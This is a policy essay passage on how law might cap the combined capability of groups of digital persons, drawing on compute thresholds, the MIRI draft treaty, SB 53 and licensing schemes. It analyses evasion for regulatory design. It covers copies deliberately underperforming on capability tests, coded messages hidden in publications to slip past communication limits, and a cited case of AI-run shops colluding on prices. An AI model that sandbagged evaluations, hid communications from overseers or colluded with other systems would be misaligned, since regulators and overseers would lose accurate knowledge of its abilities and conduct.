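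Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating companies instead of models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less computing power to train. They suggest the law might apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research.

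Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A team of digital persons can change in a similar way, since the same 10,000 minds could become much more capable by reorganising. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose a ceiling on ability, and the duties they discuss range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

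They think companies would struggle to evade such a law by splitting up. Courts can already disregard sham divisions between companies, and an attempt would be obvious because so few companies develop the most advanced AI. This argument is weaker for digital persons, because anyone with enough hardware could start a large group.

The most detailed limit on hardware comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans clusters of more than 16 H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster, whoever owns them, if they are in the same place, have links faster than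 25 gigabits per second or work on the same job.

| Rule | What it measures | What it adds together | Why the 10,000 copies might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| US position limits | Futures contracts | Accounts under common ownership or control, or with an agreement | They own themselves and may never have discussed an agreement |
| SB 53, revenue | Annual revenue | A developer and its affiliates | A secret project may earn nothing |
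| SB 53 and EU AI Act, computing | Operations used in training | All the training of one model | An emulated brain needs no training run |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | Annual research spending | A company's own spending | Each copy could form her own company |
| Draft treaty | Chip capacity and memory | Chips that share a site, a fast link or a job | Small separate clusters might be enough if emulation were cheap |

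The treaty mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues warn that if a system were already dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more invasive. A law on digital persons would face that problem from the start.

### The number of copies

The simplest group ceiling would limit how many copies of a person may run at once. Every host could register the people on its machines, and inspectors could compare the register with what was running. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with full access who reports whether a crime is being committed and then discards her memories of the visit. They add that cryptography may make some activities easier to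 hide.

A limit of 100 copies per person would stop the project in its original form. But its founder could persuade 99 colleagues to make 100 copies each, giving her 10,000 workers again. Because the new team would be made up of copies of 100 different people, it might do better research than the old one, but it would be harder to use for a crime. Limiting copies per person therefore does more to prevent superorganisms than to limit the work a group can do.

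The law could instead count everyone in the project, whatever their origin. It would then have to allow for how fast they run. It would also have to count the staff of contractors and subsidiaries, or the founder could divide her workforce among them. An informal alliance would be harder to count, since its members might not share an employer. A limit on copies per person avoids that difficulty if the register records each copy's origin. Otherwise the founder might alter her copies slightly and register them as new people.

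Enforcement raises a problem that commodity regulators do not have. A trader with too many contracts can sell some, but nobody may delete a person for being the 101st copy. The authorities could punish whoever made her and forbid her to work with the other 100, but she would still need hardware to run on and perhaps a job.

### Computing power under common control

Limiting a group's computing power would restrict both how many members it has and how fast they run, since both depend on hardware. The limit would still apply to two people who merge, because they would still need hardware to run on. Inspectors could track chip sales and electricity consumption and visit data centres, which are among the methods Scher and colleagues propose for finding AI chips.

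A limit on chips is difficult to convert into a number of minds, and the same limit might rule out even one digital person or allow more than a hundred. The treaty's 16 chips can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. On the lowest estimate that Sotala cites, one emulated brain at human speed needs 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 chips. If a human-level program needed only 10¹⁴, as in Karnofsky's example, 16 chips could run 158 copies.

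Better software would also let more minds run under the same limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If emulation improved at the same rate, hardware that once ran 100 copies could run 24,300 five years later. Their treaty lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. A group ceiling would probably need a similar power, and people would have to plan their lives around a limit that could change at short notice.

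The law should add up the computing power of machines under common control, meaning that the same decision-maker directs their work, whoever owns them. This would include subsidiaries' machines and rented servers. Ownership would be a poor basis for the total because a hosting company might own the machines on which a million unrelated people live, and their combined ability would not measure what the company could do. A contractor who chose her own methods and served several clients would normally not be counted, so a project could get around the limit by buying much of its research from nominally independent laboratories. The commodity rule on implied agreements might cover some of these arrangements, though a regulator would have to distinguish a secret alliance from ordinary trade.

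Counting affiliates together under one limit can also push independent organisations to coordinate. Markets Media reported a complaint that one of the CFTC's proposals would make companies coordinate their trading with joint ventures they partly owned but did not manage, because they would share a single limit. Two laboratories with a common investor might likewise have to agree on who could run which minds, even if they might otherwise have had no contact.

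The choice of what to count could also create bad incentives. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that accounting standards avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety staff counted towards a project's limit, the project would have a reason to replace them with researchers, but if they were excluded, it would have a reason to classify its researchers as safety staff.

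### Communication between minds

A government worried about pooling could limit communication directly. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 gigabits per second because ordinary internet connections outside data centres are slower. Speech at 150 words a minute, sent as plain text, takes about 120 bits per second, so a link just below the threshold could carry about 200 million conversations at once. The limit would make it harder to train an AI system across several sites and might prevent some merged minds, but it would hardly affect the 10,000 copies, who talk in words.

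The amount of data is a poor guide to its importance. In Park and colleagues' packing experiment, one agent greatly improved another's method after reading only a short description. A copy who moved to another team would take everything she knew with her, so the law would also have to count staff transfers as communication.

If the law instead limited each person to ten contacts, the copies could still relay a message to all 10,000 of them in five steps. The limit would have to apply to the whole network, including contractors and anyone else who relayed messages.

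A research field would then count as one group, because its members read each other's papers. The law could avoid this by exempting whatever people publish. A limit on how many minds may confer in private would restrict a secret project much more than open science, since scientists can usually publish their findings. This seems the most promising form of a communication limit. But it would also restrict hospitals, which have to keep patients' records private, and companies with legitimate trade secrets. Members of an alliance could also agree on a code and then communicate through harmless-looking publications. Anthropic's competing shops didn't even need a code, since they fixed prices by reading public listings. Enforcing the limit would require officials to know who was talking to whom, which is a dangerous power to give any government.

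### Tests for the whole organisation

A group ceiling is supposed to limit ability, and headcounts, chips and messages are all substitutes for measuring it. An inspector could measure ability more directly by giving the whole organisation a set of problems to solve with its usual equipment and connections. The law might forbid any group to score above a fixed standard. The 10,000 copies would score above it if they tried their best, whether they worked as one company or 50.

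Copies being tested under such a limit would have a good reason not to do their best. They could all hold back in the same way, and people outside the project might not know what they could really do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for those abilities. An honest organisation might likewise prefer not to find out how capable it was.

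The result would also depend heavily on which problems the test used, since a group's advantage over its members varies so much from task to task. A score that combined vaccine design with political strategy might hide a dangerous strength in one of them. The project could also leave its contractors and allies out of the test and then use their help afterwards.

A one-week examination of 10,000 people would also take more than 190 person-years of expert labour, and the project might recruit thousands more as soon as the examination ended.

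SB 53 includes useful criteria for choosing among these measures. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple it is to decide this, and whether outsiders can check the decision. A test of the whole organisation does badly on all three, since even its founders cannot know the score before the organisation exists. Counting copies and chips does better. Regulators could use these counts to find large organisations, then test the few that caused most concern.

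### What a low ceiling would forbid

To stop the 10,000 copies, the ceiling would have to be lower than the combined ability of 10,000 experts. If a government allowed half that number, the team behind a 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson would exceed the limit, because the paper had more than 5,000 authors. England's National Health Service employs more than a million people, and although most are not experts, its medical staff alone would exceed the limit.

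The law would forbid different organisations depending on what it measured. The health service would break a limit on the number of people under common control, but the physicists might not, because they work for many different universities. A limit on private communication would restrict physicists who shared unpublished data more than surgeons in different towns who had never spoken. An exemption for teams that mostly work separately would allow the hospitals to keep operating. But their staff could start working together on something else, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring them, and the law would begin to govern conduct instead of ability.

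A low ceiling could also delay valuable research. If curing a disease took 100,000 person-years of work, 10,000 experts could do it in ten years and 1,000 experts in a hundred. Ten groups of 1,000 might take only a little more than ten years if they divided the problem and shared their results. But ten groups developing a weapon could do the same. Whatever reduces the burden of a group ceiling on scientists tends to make the ceiling easier for others to evade, apart from the exemption for published work, which plotters would find hard to use.

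The ceiling would also limit the state, and a state that obeyed it might be unable to enforce it. A regulator with 5,000 experts might have to supervise hundreds of groups of the same size, some allied. Bostrom and Shulman point out that better coordination among companies can produce cartels that frustrate regulation, while better coordination at a higher level can help a state control them. They also expect that superorganisms spread over several countries could survive action by any one country.

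### Exempting public bodies

The easiest solution would be to exempt public hospitals, universities, courts and police. Governments already treat their own activities differently. SB 53, for example, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An exemption would keep essential services running and give the police enough capacity to deal with illegal groups.

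The best objection to a limit on organisations is that it would exempt the state, the organisation most able to abuse its power. The law would keep every domestic rival too small to match the state's abilities. A ruler could also use the exemption for private ends by calling a group of loyal copies a government department.

A government could reduce this danger by exempting separate institutions rather than the whole state. Bostrom and Shulman think AI security and military forces should exist only under the joint control of several parts of society. Under the draft treaty, a large permitted training run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Similarly, a police force of digital persons might need approval from the courts and the legislature before expanding, as well as inspectors who are not copies of its officers.

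States have sometimes accepted limits on themselves. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But those powers were rivals who could watch each other's shipyards. Citizens would be in a weaker position to enforce a limit on their own government, which could hide copies of digital persons more easily than battleships.

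### Licensing large groups

A law could also let any organisation exceed the ceiling if it obtains a licence. The draft treaty uses a similar system for training AI. Small runs need no permission, medium-sized ones need approval and monitoring, and the largest are illegal, although officials can make exceptions for uses such as medicine. A law on digital persons might exempt groups of fewer than 1,000 and license larger ones on conditions such as a stated purpose, outside inspections and a limit on how many members are copies of one person. These conditions would rule out a secret project but probably not a hospital.

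The licensing body might resemble one that Lawfare describes for AI companies. All developers of the most advanced AI would have to join a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law. They could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation's experts might understand the industry better than civil servants do. Lawfare argues that careful design can reduce the two risks critics raise, that such a body would stifle the industry or that the industry would control it.

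Industry control of licensing would be especially dangerous here, because a law meant to prevent concentrated power could end up protecting a few very large groups. Licensed groups would be the only private organisations able to understand what the others were doing, so officials would depend on them for advice. They could use that influence to have competitors denied licences, and the ceiling would stop unlicensed competitors from growing large enough to challenge them.

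Strict rules might make this less likely, for example by requiring the licensing body to approve every applicant who met published conditions, whatever their purpose. But the body would need some test of purpose to stop a group that met every formal condition and openly intended harm. Officials applying that test could also turn down a trade union or an opposition party because they disliked its aims.

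### Limiting a group's share

A government could limit each group to a share of society's total capacity instead of a fixed number. If there were a million digital experts and the limit were 2 per cent, the largest lawful group would have 20,000 members, so the 10,000 copies would be legal. If there were only 100,000 experts, the same copies would make up 10 per cent of the total and would be illegal.

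A limit set as a share of the total would address the worry that one group could overpower everybody else, because that depends on relative strength. It would also let hospitals and research teams grow with the economy. Commodity regulators have used the same idea. Markets Media described one early CFTC proposal that set a limit at 25 per cent of the supply available for delivery.

The effect of a cap set as a share depends on the total it is measured against. SB 27, a Californian bill introduced in December 2026, would limit the share of a company's computing power that it could use for AI research and development. According to Mowshowitz, one commentator who likes other parts of the bill is worried about such fractional caps. Under a 20 per cent cap, for example, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, it could use 40,000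 for research. A limit based on society's total capacity would avoid this, but someone would have to measure that total, including hidden machines.

The strongest objection to a share limit is that some dangers do not depend on relative size. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number as well as their share of all chips. If designing a devastating weapon takes 10,000 experts, it hardly matters whether they make up 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the population. Growth could make things worse, because a 1 per cent limit in a society of a million experts allows up to 100 groups of 10,000, each large enough to design the weapon.

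Alliances would also weaken the limit, since 26 groups with 2 per cent each would together have more than half of all capacity. A group could also break the law without growing. Suppose it has 20,000 members out of a million people, exactly 2 per cent. A large employer in another city then closes, and 200,000 people pause themselves because they can no longer pay for hardware. The group now has 2.5 per cent of running capacity, and 4,000 of its members would have to leave or stop working until the others could afford to come back.
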